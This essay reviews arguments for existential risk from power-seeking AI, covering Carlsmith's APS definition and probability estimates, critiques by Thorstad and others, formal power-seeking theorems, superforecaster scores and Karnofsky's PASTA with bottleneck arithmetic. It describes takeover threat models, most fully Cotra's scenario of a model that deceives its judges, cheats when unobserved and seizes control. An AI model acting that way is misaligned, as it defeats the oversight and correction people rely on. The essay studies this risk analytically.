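The argument requires a stronger claim than Goal Pursuit. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It holds that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Agents can pursue some power without going that far. Most people want a salary, for example, but few rob banks and hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

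Carlsmith's 2021 report contains a partial answer. People's restraint depends a lot on their circumstances, since they have rivals of similar ability, they face laws, and large amounts of power are hard to get. Most people don't try to found a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This shows that people will take power when it is easy to get, but not that they would abandon their scruples for it, because picking up the cheque need not hurt anyone, and Thorstad's bank robbery would.

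The argument therefore depends heavily on how bad an AI's objectives are. Thorstad notes that a system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but wouldn't destroy civilisation. The argument only works if systems give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad doubts that the known failures of training are that severe. One agent that learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys for their own sake, but it was a very simple system. Thorstad also told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

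That exchange shows that the model understands what people want. Carlsmith had already argued that any very capable system will probably have this understanding, and that the main difficulty is getting the system to pursue what people want for its own sake. An answer to a hypothetical question is also poor evidence of what a system would do with real power.

### Can mathematics settle it?

Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the norm. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, imagines an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

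Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in the current state, and V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from that state onwards, with each reward multiplied by γ for every step into the future. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) makes power reflect only the agent's ability to shape the future, and the fraction in front keeps power finite as γ approaches 1.

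The main results are that states with more options have more power for "most" reward functions, and that keeping options open is usually the best choice. To see what "most" means, suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three states, in any of which it can stay. The agent is patient, so it will go wherever the best state is. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The best reward is in the room in 18 of these and in the shutdown state in six, so three quarters of the assignments favour avoiding shutdown.

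Thorstad objects that, even if agents avoid shutdown, we don't know that they would disempower anyone. An agent might want to keep running so that it can save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense. In his formal work, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but he argues that disempowering humans might close options off because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

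Thorstad also shows that the counting argument can easily give the opposite result. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has seven states and the room still has three, the best reward is in Dreamland 70% of the time. If real agents would choose Dreamland for this reason, engineers have an easy way to neutralise them. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do, and the original result about shutdown is weak evidence too.

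A more basic problem is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on a reshuffled version of them. Carlsmith's post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes a similar point with an analogy from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most ways of arranging car parts don't produce a working car, but this is no reason to think that a particular car won't work, because somebody arranged its parts on purpose. We need to know how well developers can shape a system's motives, and we can't learn that by counting possible motives.

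Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Both had argued that the existing arguments didn't show that agents would seek power, without claiming to prove that they won't. Tarsney imagines an agent whose goals we know nothing about, represents its choices as a branching tree, and concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in several precise senses. However, no such measure of power can rank every pair of options. If one option gives an agent control of a laboratory and another gives it control of a newspaper, we may be unable to say which offers more power without knowing what the agent wants, and in that case the hypothesis that power is a convergent goal doesn't predict which option it will choose.

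Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense because power to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants. The result assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which Carlsmith's definition does not require. Tarsney doubts the usual argument that all highly optimised agents must maximise expected utility, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to APS systems.

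### When seeking power is worth it

Carlsmith has conceded part of the criticism, writing in the 2025 essay that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. An AI's reasons to seek power have to outweigh its reasons not to, so having some reason to seek it isn't enough.

Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has an even chance of success, but if she succeeds she will have to flee abroad under a new identity. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how much she fears failure, and how happy she is in her job. As a rough expected-value calculation, she steals if

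p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S,

where *p* is the probability of success, *A* is the value of the prize, *I* is her reluctance to do what it takes, *F* is how bad failure would be, and *S* is the value of carrying on as normal. When *p* is one half, this means that *A* must exceed 2S + I + F, which is a demanding condition.

If a superintelligent AI could take over the world almost without effort, in many different ways, then *p* is close to 1 and the fear of failure hardly matters. *I* may be close to zero, because with so many routes the AI can probably find one that breaks none of its rules. The condition then reduces to A > S, so even a slight preference for having taken over is enough. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk relied heavily on this extreme case. He has some doubts even here, because developers might be able to instil enough prohibitions, including one against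 taking over, to block most of the routes.

Carlsmith and Tarsney thus reach similar conclusions by different methods. A system's capability affects whether it has reason to seek power, as well as whether it would succeed. Outperforming the best humans at a few important tasks is far short of being able to take over the world easily, so for many APS systems the case for expecting a takeover attempt is much weaker than the classic argument suggests. These systems can still have reason to take smaller actions, such as misleading a supervisor, if they are easy and carry little risk.

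### A low bar

Carlsmith deliberately set the capability bar low, favoring what is necessary for danger over what is sufficient. He says that some systems above the bar might not be very threatening, even in aggregate. He has never heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and he doubts that one exists.

That doubt is reasonable because how dangerous an ability is depends on what everyone else can do, including other AI systems. The same hacking ability could be much less dangerous a year later. A threshold high enough to guarantee danger under any conditions would leave out systems that are dangerous only under some.

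The planning conditions are not sufficient either. The 2021 definition doesn't require long-term goals, but the 2025 essay says that, for the most worrying kinds of power-seeking, a system must care about outcomes far enough ahead to have time to gain power and use it. An AI that has ten minutes to finish a piece of code may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. The system must also stick to its plan and consider seizing power among its options, and an APS system might do neither.

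### Where is the agent?

Another objection is that the definition requires the AI itself to have planning and awareness, when people could supply both. Suppose an intelligence agency has an AI that is better than any human at hacking and persuasion but does only what it is told. Officials decide whom to attack, when to hide and how to use each success to gain more influence. The AI has advanced capabilities but neither of the other two properties, yet the officials might use it to take permanent control of a country, or of the world. People also supplied the strategy for Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

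Carlsmith doesn't deny that this could happen. He says in his 2021 report that it covers only one of many ways to worry about AI, and he counts nations, corporations and other groups made up largely of people as human agents. In the 2025 essay he likewise doesn't call something an "AI agent" if significant parts of it are humans. One practical reason to draw the line here is that laws and access controls might stop the officials from misusing an obedient machine, but would not correct the objectives of one that had stopped obeying.

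But the line blurs as people do less of the work. Carlsmith notes that if a person's contribution doesn't meaningfully constrain what the whole system does, it may not matter whether a human or an AI provides it. If the agency's AI began to propose the targets and the timing, and the officials approved every proposal unread, the human contribution would no longer be significant, and the agency would be an APS system. Carlsmith expects competition to push in this direction, because humans will slow their machines down.

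Others suspect that words like "agent", "plan" and "objective" are misleading when applied to machines. Carlsmith shares the worry, and lists muddled abstractions of this kind among the most likely ways for his argument to go wrong. Someone may use "planning" in a weak sense to show that a system qualifies, and then in a strong sense to predict what it will do. MuZero plans well enough to meet the definition, but that is no reason to expect every planner to scheme. Carlsmith tried to avoid this problem by requiring planning and awareness robust enough to support the prediction of power-seeking. But this could make the hypothesis hard to refute, because if a system failed to seek power when power would have helped it, we might conclude that it had never been planning in the required sense.

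Carlsmith answers that the argument can't easily do without these concepts. We could speak simply of AI systems that cause catastrophes, but that wouldn't explain why we should expect any. He does sketch an alternative based on how training generalises. If a system reliably brings about some result in many complicated situations, we might expect it to do so in a new one, and to seek power if that is the way to get the result there. He finds this less convincing than the version with agents. When developers could see the system seeking power, they will presumably have trained it not to, and we can't tell from the alternative argument which of the two lessons it will carry into the new situation.

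## Did the APS definition make the argument for catastrophe easier to test?

Carlsmith wrote the APS definition for an argument with six premises, so that readers could say which ones they doubted and by how much. Carlsmith scores each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The percentages below are his from April 2021, and the labels are the ones his reviewers later used. By 2070:

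1. Timelines: it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. Alignment Difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. High-Impact Failures: some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great harm, say more than $1 trillion of damage between them (65%).
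5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity (40%).
6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The total is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

The definition matters to every premise except Catastrophe, which is about whether a future without human control would be bad. Timelines is a forecast of when APS systems become possible. Incentives depends on the planning and awareness conditions. Carlsmith takes it for granted that people will want to automate science, engineering and strategy. He gives Incentives a 20% chance of being false, mostly because people might automate these tasks with specialised programs that don't add up to an APS system. An incentive in his sense doesn't require anyone to want the dangerous feature. If people can only build flammable tables,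 they have an incentive to build them, even if buyers would prefer fireproof ones.

Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures rely on instrumental convergence, which requires systems that plan and understand power. Carlsmith's 40% for Alignment Difficulty is a compromise. He expects it to be very hard to build a useful APS system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it will meet, and training against visible power-seeking might help a lot. Disempowerment depends mainly on how capable the systems are. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of losing control of the world, although Carlsmith thinks a world that had let this much damage happen would be in a dire position.

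He warned readers not to rely much on the total. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he entered low and high values for all the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%, but he gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had revised. Doubling Disempowerment to 80% would have been enough, and would mean he had become much less confident that humanity could recover from failures. Raising Timelines to 90% and Alignment Difficulty to 60% would also have been enough, but would mean he expected APS systems to be likelier by 2070 and harder to align.

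### The reviewers and the superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to score the same premises. Carlsmith (2021) published the results in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which eventually grew to twelve reviews. The reviewers include four academic philosophers, several AI risk researchers, an anonymous software engineer and an anonymous computer scientist. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

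The questionnaire, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked reviewers for objections to each step and a rough probability for each premise, assuming the earlier premises were true. It explained that even a rough number is better than a word like "plausible". One version suggested thinking in terms of bets. If you would rather win $10,000 when a ten-sided die lands on a chosen face than when the event happens, you consider the event less than 10% likely.

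In 2023, 21 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, answered almost the same questions. The forecasting company Good Judgment ran the exercise and Open Philanthropy funded it, according to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, where others joined them, and updated their answers in May 2023. The figures below are medians of each person's last forecast.

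| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% or less to 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | under 0.1% to 98% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

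Soares merged some of the six premises, so his answers appear only in the rows for Timelines and for all six. The lowest figure for Catastrophe may come from a misreading of the question, and the next lowest is 50%.

The highest overall estimate, from Soares, is almost four million times the lowest, from Thorstad. The median of the twelve is just under 3%, close to Carlsmith's figure, but the estimates vary too widely for the median to be very informative.

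The superforecasters' answers are more informative, because they were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Multiplying their medians for Timelines, Incentives and Alignment Difficulty gives 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They expected APS systems to arrive, expected people to want them, and thought safe ones would probably be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. But they didn't expect this to end in disaster, and they differed most from Carlsmith on Disempowerment, which he thought eight times as likely as they did.

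The superforecasters also gave only 40% to Catastrophe, but Carlsmith regards that premise as largely a matter of ethics, where a good forecasting record is less relevant. Replacing their answer on Catastrophe with his also makes little difference to the overall estimate, raising the product of their six medians from about 0.2% to 0.5%.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little in response. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers, he found few of the written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future. He also noted that superforecasters had given low numbers in a separate tournament on existential risks, even after arguing with experts. A participant in that tournament replied that there had been hardly any arguing, at least in their subgroup.

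### Did they disagree about AI or about the definition?

Much of the disagreement over Disempowerment is about how the world would respond. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, put the probability of Disempowerment at 20%, arguing that powerful agents with bad aims already exist and mostly hold each other in check. Aschenbrenner's examples include China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and one of the world's largest militaries. Aschenbrenner expected many other AI systems to be available to fight a misaligned one, and thought disaster would require either a sudden leap in one system's abilities or a long deception by many systems at once.

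Carlsmith replied that no single system needs to take over the world. No single human rules the Earth, and humans compete with each other constantly, but chimpanzees are still powerless compared with us. The relevant question is whether people, with the tools they can control, could keep up with the combined power of misaligned APS systems.

The definition was useful in an exchange between Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith. Aschenbrenner hoped that narrow AI systems built for defence could stop an APS system from hacking its way to power. Carlsmith thought APS systems might have an advantage because they can make elaborate plans and understand their situation, but he admitted that this assumption was worth questioning and that it would be a great comfort if it were false. They might not have noticed the assumption if they had been arguing about "AGI", because that term doesn't separate planning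 from an advanced system's other abilities.

Other disagreements came from the wording. One superforecaster submitted two sets of forecasts, one for each of two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them because they were distorting the median. Two of the invited reviewers, Thorstad and the forecaster Eli Lifland, also wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness.

The longest misunderstanding was about planning. In answering Open Philanthropy's questions, Garfinkel treated planning as a way for a system to improve its behaviour by practising in an internal simulation instead of the real world. On this view, a simple neural network can't plan once its training is over, because it can't improve. Carlsmith used "planning" to mean deciding what to do by working out the consequences, which a network could still do every time it acts, even if it never changes again.

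If planning is one way of acquiring a behaviour, a system could learn the same behaviour by trial and error, so it is unclear why the definition should include planning. If planning is how the finished system makes decisions, it lets the system notice that power would be useful. Garfinkel later wrote that he and Carlsmith still hadn't managed to understand each other on this point. Garfinkel's 15% for Alignment Difficulty is well below Carlsmith's 40%, but we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the misunderstanding.

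Garfinkel also suggested a simpler definition, under which an APS system is one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant, long-lasting power over its users. Carlsmith objected that this would include a system that can describe such actions but never acts on its own plans. He also wanted to measure capabilities against today's world, so that a system would still qualify if better defences everywhere kept it from gaining much power.

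### The missing premise

Several of the premises depend on instrumental convergence, but it isn't a premise itself. A reader who doubts it has to assign a lower probability to one of the premises, most naturally Alignment Difficulty. If systems with slightly wrong objectives don't usually seek power, building one that doesn't seek power shouldn't be especially hard.

Thorstad and Garfinkel both doubted the instrumental convergence hypothesis, and they gave Alignment Difficulty the two lowest scores, 0.1% and 15%. In a review, Thorstad asked for a more positive argument in the hypothesis's favour, and in 2023 argued against Carlsmith's report that an agent need not pursue power just because power would be useful to it. Carlsmith later conceded part of this objection. A seventh premise for instrumental convergence would have made the disagreement easier to see.

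Garfinkel made a similar objection with the example of a couch potato, someone who plays video games all day and runs the occasional errand. Such a person makes plans and understands what power is, which meets two of the three conditions for an APS system, but is no threat to anyone. Carlsmith replied that a harmless couch potato may be easy to build, but that developers would need one that also meets the remaining condition, outperforming the best humans at something like science or military strategy. At that level, he argued, even modest objectives could become dangerous. He conceded that some excellent human scientists resemble couch potatoes in many ways, so it isn't hard to imagine a machine becoming better at science without seeking much more power.

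### How a low bar changes the scores

Because the capability bar is low, some APS systems may be fairly harmless, and Carlsmith told readers to remember this when assigning probabilities. A lower bar raises the chance that someone will be able to build an APS system by 2070. It should also reduce the chance of a bad outcome once APS systems exist, because the average one is less dangerous.

For example, suppose we relax the bar so that Timelines rises from 65% to 80%, and all the newly included systems are harmless. The overall risk hasn't changed, so if we adjust only Disempowerment, it has to fall from 40% to 32.5%:

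0.65 × 0.40 = 0.80 × 0.325 = 0.26.

If a reader raised Timelines but left Disempowerment at 40%, their estimate of the total risk would rise from 5.1% to 6.3% only because the wording had changed. Some of the offsetting reduction belongs in High-Impact Failures rather than Disempowerment, since harmless systems are unlikely to do a trillion dollars of damage.

The superforecasters may have been responding to the APS definition's low threshold. They gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by then. Carlsmith points out that these answers are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he wonders whether the difference justifies such a large gap.

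The low bar for APS systems explains at most part of why the superforecasters thought Disempowerment so unlikely. If APS systems short of AGI could never disempower anyone, all the danger would come from the half of the APS scenarios that also include AGI. If the earlier premises are also at least as likely to hold in those scenarios, the superforecasters' 5% for Disempowerment would become at most about 10% when AGI exists. That is still only a quarter of Carlsmith's figure, so most of the disagreement must be about whether people could contain dangerous systems.

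### Too many steps?

Multiplying many probabilities can produce a low total even if every step looks likely. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and six at 80% give 26%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, calls underestimating a probability in this way the "multiple stage fallacy".

Carlsmith acknowledged the problem and described several ways it can arise. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. To score Disempowerment, for instance, they have to picture a world that has already allowed misaligned AI to do enormous damage, and whose institutions may therefore be worse than they hoped. People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total. The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false. Scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives,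 or a system that isn't an APS system might seek power anyway. Carlsmith therefore described his estimate as a lower bound and said he would probably add a percentage point or two.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought the figure much too low. He argued, among other objections, that the argument should list the things that have to go right for humanity to survive. Lifland (2022), in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, similarly complained that Carlsmith had asked how we might avoid a catastrophe instead of how we might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Reaching that state might require people to solve the technical problem and restrain every reckless developer for decades. Multiplying the chances of those successes would make survival look unlikely,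 through the same bias that makes catastrophe look unlikely when the chances of its steps are multiplied. A commenter on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that 5% means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which is a lot of confidence.

Carlsmith answered in the same discussion that refusing to divide a claim into steps can hide how many things have to be true for it to hold. In the appendix to his report, he also restated the argument with three premises. These were that APS systems become feasible (65%), that safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones (35%), and that the dangerous ones disempower humans on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is again about 5%. He also turned the premises round to calculate the chance of avoiding catastrophe:

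0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) ≈ 0.95.

This is a weak defence, because Carlsmith had already settled on his original numbers and tried to make the new versions consistent with them. He said he didn't think the exercise did much to prevent bias.

A better test is to also ask people for a direct estimate and compare it with the product of their answers. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but his direct estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, compared with their direct estimate of 1%. Garfinkel was surprised that his answers implied 0.4%, because he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. Part of the superforecasters' gap may arise because multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the products. Still, the direct estimate was higher in all three cases, by a factor of about 1.5 to 5. The critics are probably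 right that the method lowers the total, but the effect is far smaller than the spread among the reviewers.

### Did the term travel?

A precise definition is only useful if people remember it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic quoted a passage from Carlsmith's report as though it defined the kind of AI Carlsmith was worried about. Carlsmith replied that it wasn't his definition and repeated the three properties.

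In a comment on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, Yudkowsky mocked Carlsmith's estimate for including "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". Another commenter, who agreed that Carlsmith's report committed the multiple stage fallacy, pointed out two errors. An APS system is much more specific than "agentic AI", since it also needs advanced capabilities and strategic awareness, and the 80% was the chance of "strong incentives" to build one, not the chance that anyone would try. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

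These are only two cases, but both critics knew the report well enough to attack it. "Agentic AI" is easier to remember than three conditions and an acronym, but it leaves out most of what Carlsmith included in his definition.

Participants then tried to arrange a bet on the Incentives premise but didn't get very far. Carlsmith had defined APS systems carefully, but the rest of the premise was too vague to bet on because nobody could say what counted as a strong incentive. One participant suggested more than $1 billion of spending a year, while the commenter who had corrected Yudkowsky had something much larger in mind. That commenter also wanted to exclude a future in which other kinds of AI had made human intellectual work obsolete before anyone had much reason to build APS systems. Another participant complained that the report gave hardly any indication of what "strong" meant.

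### What the definition added

Garfinkel called the concept of an APS system "a large improvement" on transformative AI and AGI, and the exchange with Aschenbrenner supports this. Its main contribution was to separate what a system can do from how it decides what to do. Carlsmith needed that separation to ask, in the Incentives premise, whether people will want planning and strategic awareness or will get the same work done without them.

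Most of what we learned from the reviews came from dividing the argument into premises, not from the APS definition. The division showed that the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the difficulty of building safe systems, but much less worried about humans losing control of the world. We could have learned this with a different threshold, such as HLMI. That would have avoided the disputes about planning and awareness, but it would have left out weaker systems.

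Neither the definition nor the premises made the argument easy to test against events. Carlsmith said he hadn't worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market, and he encouraged others to make them more precise. Settling even the Timelines premise would require a judge to decide whether a system really plans, and Carlsmith and Garfinkel couldn't agree on what planning was.

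## What is PASTA, and why define AI by the research it can do?

Karnofsky counts AI as PASTA if it can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, regardless of how it works internally. The definition therefore avoids the dispute about planning.

PASTA could be one system or many. Karnofsky's simplest picture, which he calls wildly impractical, is a single AI that plays a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". Its moves include downloading papers, designing experiments and designing manufacturing processes, and human judges score how much each move speeds up science. He expects something messier, in which companies train some AIs to write papers, others to criticise blueprints or look for errors, and "manager" AIs to hand out the work. Each system might have its own paying customers, and nobody would have to set out to build PASTA.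 PASTA would exist once some set of these systems could together do everything in research that used to require a person.

No single system in the set has to be general, since one could be a program that only checks papers for mistakes. But together the systems have to cover all the work of research, so AI that proposes brilliant experiments and leaves people to run them is not PASTA.

### The feedback loop

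Karnofsky asks for completeness because he is interested in a loop, which only closes if AI can do every step:

1. AI systems produce new ideas, including ideas for AI that works better or costs less to run.
2. Those ideas make it possible to run more AI researchers, or better ones.
3. The larger or abler workforce produces ideas faster, and the loop starts again.

With human researchers, the loop breaks at step 2, because a scientist who invents a faster chip has not created any more scientists. The number of scientists depends on the size of the population, and each one takes decades to raise and educate. Computers already help with research, but people still have to do part of it, so slow population growth limits progress. PASTA systems could make copies of themselves, including temporary ones, and run them at different speeds. Karnofsky argues that they could be enough for explosive progress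 if they were only as good as humans at making more PASTA systems, without being cleverer than human scientists.

Whether the loop speeds up also depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose each doubling of the AI workforce takes *k* times as much research as the previous one. The workforce is twice as large each time, so each doubling takes *k*/2 times as long. If *k* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. If *k* is 3, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so growth keeps slowing.

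Researchers usually describe this balance with *r*, the returns to research effort. An *r* above 1 corresponds to a *k* below 2. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion if AI fully automated AI research, but notes that this finding relies on limited data and simplified models.

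Step 2 also doesn't distinguish between having more researchers and having better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models what happens when AI improves in only one of these ways. If AI learns to do more kinds of research task but doesn't need less computing power for each, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the acceleration doesn't last. If it needs less computing power but can't take on new tasks, the tasks left to people eventually limit how fast research can go.

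### Dangerous inventions and unintended objectives

Karnofsky thinks PASTA could be dangerous because it might quickly invent technology that can wipe people out, such as bioweapons or robot armies. He also thinks PASTA systems might have objectives that nobody intended, and might deceive or defeat humans to achieve them.

The danger from inventions follows almost directly from the definition of PASTA, because AI that can do all the work of advancing technology can also advance harmful technology, unless somebody prevents it. Even if every system were perfectly obedient, people could still use the resulting weapons on each other.

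Karnofsky's argument that PASTA could develop dangerous unintended objectives depends on how it is built, since the definition doesn't specify objectives. He assumes developers would build it by trial and error, with little understanding of the result. A system might be rewarded whenever it gains control of more electric power, since advancing technology or making money often has that effect. It might then begin to pursue electric power for its own sake, and nobody might notice until the system was quite powerful. Karnofsky compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced many people who care more about status or enjoyment. If developers instead combined many limited tools and understood how they worked together, the result could still be PASTA, but this argument would not apply to it.

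Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra filled in the missing assumptions in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that develops PASTA as a single "scientist model" named Alex, whose copies can apply its general research skills to chips, biotechnology, energy and many other fields. Magma trains Alex on many kinds of difficult tasks and rewards it when human judges approve of the results. This training makes Alex a creative planner that understands how its own training works.

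Human judges make mistakes, so Alex can sometimes earn more reward by deceiving them than by being honest. In the laboratory, its best strategy is to look safe and cheat when it can get away with it. After Magma releases many copies to do research, people understand less and less of what the copies are doing. At some point, taking control of the rewards, or of everything, becomes a better strategy than pleasing the judges. If Magma caught an early attempt to take control and punished it, Alex might only learn to be more patient.

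The story assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this method of training is enough to produce a scientist model, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra adopts these assumptions to make the argument clear and doesn't claim that they are all true. Cotra's best guess was that progress would be slower and that specialised models would share the work. The scenario therefore gives a reason to fear one kind of PASTA, based on how Magma trains Alex rather than on Alex's ability to do science.

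### The last one per cent

PASTA was part of Karnofsky's series of posts on the "most important century". In a follow-up, *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky named full automation as the weakest point of the series. AI might automate 99% of what science and technology need, and the remaining 1% might hold everything up. For example, AI might be able to design experiments but not run them, or run them but not get permission from regulators. Even AI that could do everything a human does might have to wait for the results of real-world experiments.

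Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of problem, known as Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl presented the argument behind it in 1967, to show why adding processors to a computer speeds it up less than one might hope. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people who work with AI agents:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

Here *a* is the share of the work that AI automates, measured by the time it used to take, and *s* is how many times faster AI does that share. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 99 days' worth of the work 100 times as fast. The automated part now takes 0.99 days and the human part still takes one day, for a total of 1.99 days, so the project is about 50 times faster. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the human part would still take one day, so the speed-up could never exceed 100. With 90% automated, ten human days remain and the limit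 is 10.

| Share automated | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

If AI is only ten times as fast as people, it hardly matters whether it automates 99% of research or all of it. The last 1% matters when AI is extremely fast, because leaving it to people limits the overall speed-up to about a hundredfold, a limit that full automation would remove. Even a hundredfold speed-up would fit a century of progress into a year. On this arithmetic, a system that just missed being PASTA could still transform the world, although the feedback loop would not accelerate without limit.

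The objection is much stronger if 99% refers to the number of tasks. Suppose developing a drug involves 100 tasks, AI automates 99 of them, and the last one is a clinical trial that takes 40% of the time. Then *a* is only 0.6, and the speed-up can't exceed 2.5. Karnofsky's examples of running experiments and waiting for regulators are similar, since each is only a few of the tasks but may take much of the total time.

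The formula makes assumptions that may not hold for research. It assumes a fixed division between the part that speeds up and the part that doesn't, which *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) considers outdated even for computers. Scientists might avoid the slow steps, for instance by replacing some experiments with simulations. The formula also assumes a fixed amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions Gustafson's law, a well-known counterpoint that people can use extra capacity to work on more problems in the same time instead of finishing the old ones sooner.

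Another assumption is that no amount of automated work can make up for a shortage of human work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a more general limit. If AI automates a share *a* of research tasks, and computing power is unlimited, then

maximum research capacity = L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where *L* is the amount of human research labour and σ measures how easily one kind of task can substitute for another. If σ is 0, there is no substitution, and automating 99% of tasks again gives a limit of 100 times *L*. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 10,000 times. As σ approaches 1, the limit disappears. The force of the 99% objection therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured well for research.

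Economists who have looked at the rest of the economy tend to expect strong bottlenecks. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points to health care and education, which have weighed on growth and taken up a growing share of spending because they are hard to make more efficient. It cites Aghion, Jones and Jones, who argue that producing ideas also involves steps that are hard to make more efficient. Jones and Tonetti built a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas, and fitted it to US history. In the model, automation made growth accelerate, but "remarkably" slowly. That result may not apply to AI if AI can take over tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

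The bottlenecks delay useful inventions more than they protect us from dangerous ones. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) calls the hard-to-automate steps "weak links" and argues that they postpone the large economic gains but may bring the risks forward. Growth requires nearly every link to be strong, while an attacker can do enormous damage by breaking just one. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Someone making a weapon also doesn't need to prove to a regulator that it is safe. So a system could fall well short of PASTA and still pose the danger that follows most directly from PASTA's definition.

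Karnofsky accepted most of the 99% objection, but replied that automating a few industries, rather than the whole economy, might be enough. If AI could develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, each would help produce the others, and the supply of energy, materials and computing power could grow explosively. Misaligned AI might then have dangerous amounts of all three.

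This reply reduces the number of fields AI has to automate, but AI still has to automate them almost completely. They are also physical industries, where building a factory or a mine takes time. Karnofsky admitted that he hadn't shown in detail how any of this would work. He was confident partly because he had talked to many people and judged who seemed well informed, which he acknowledged was less satisfying than a list of the activities AI could automate.

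### Would AI automate research first?

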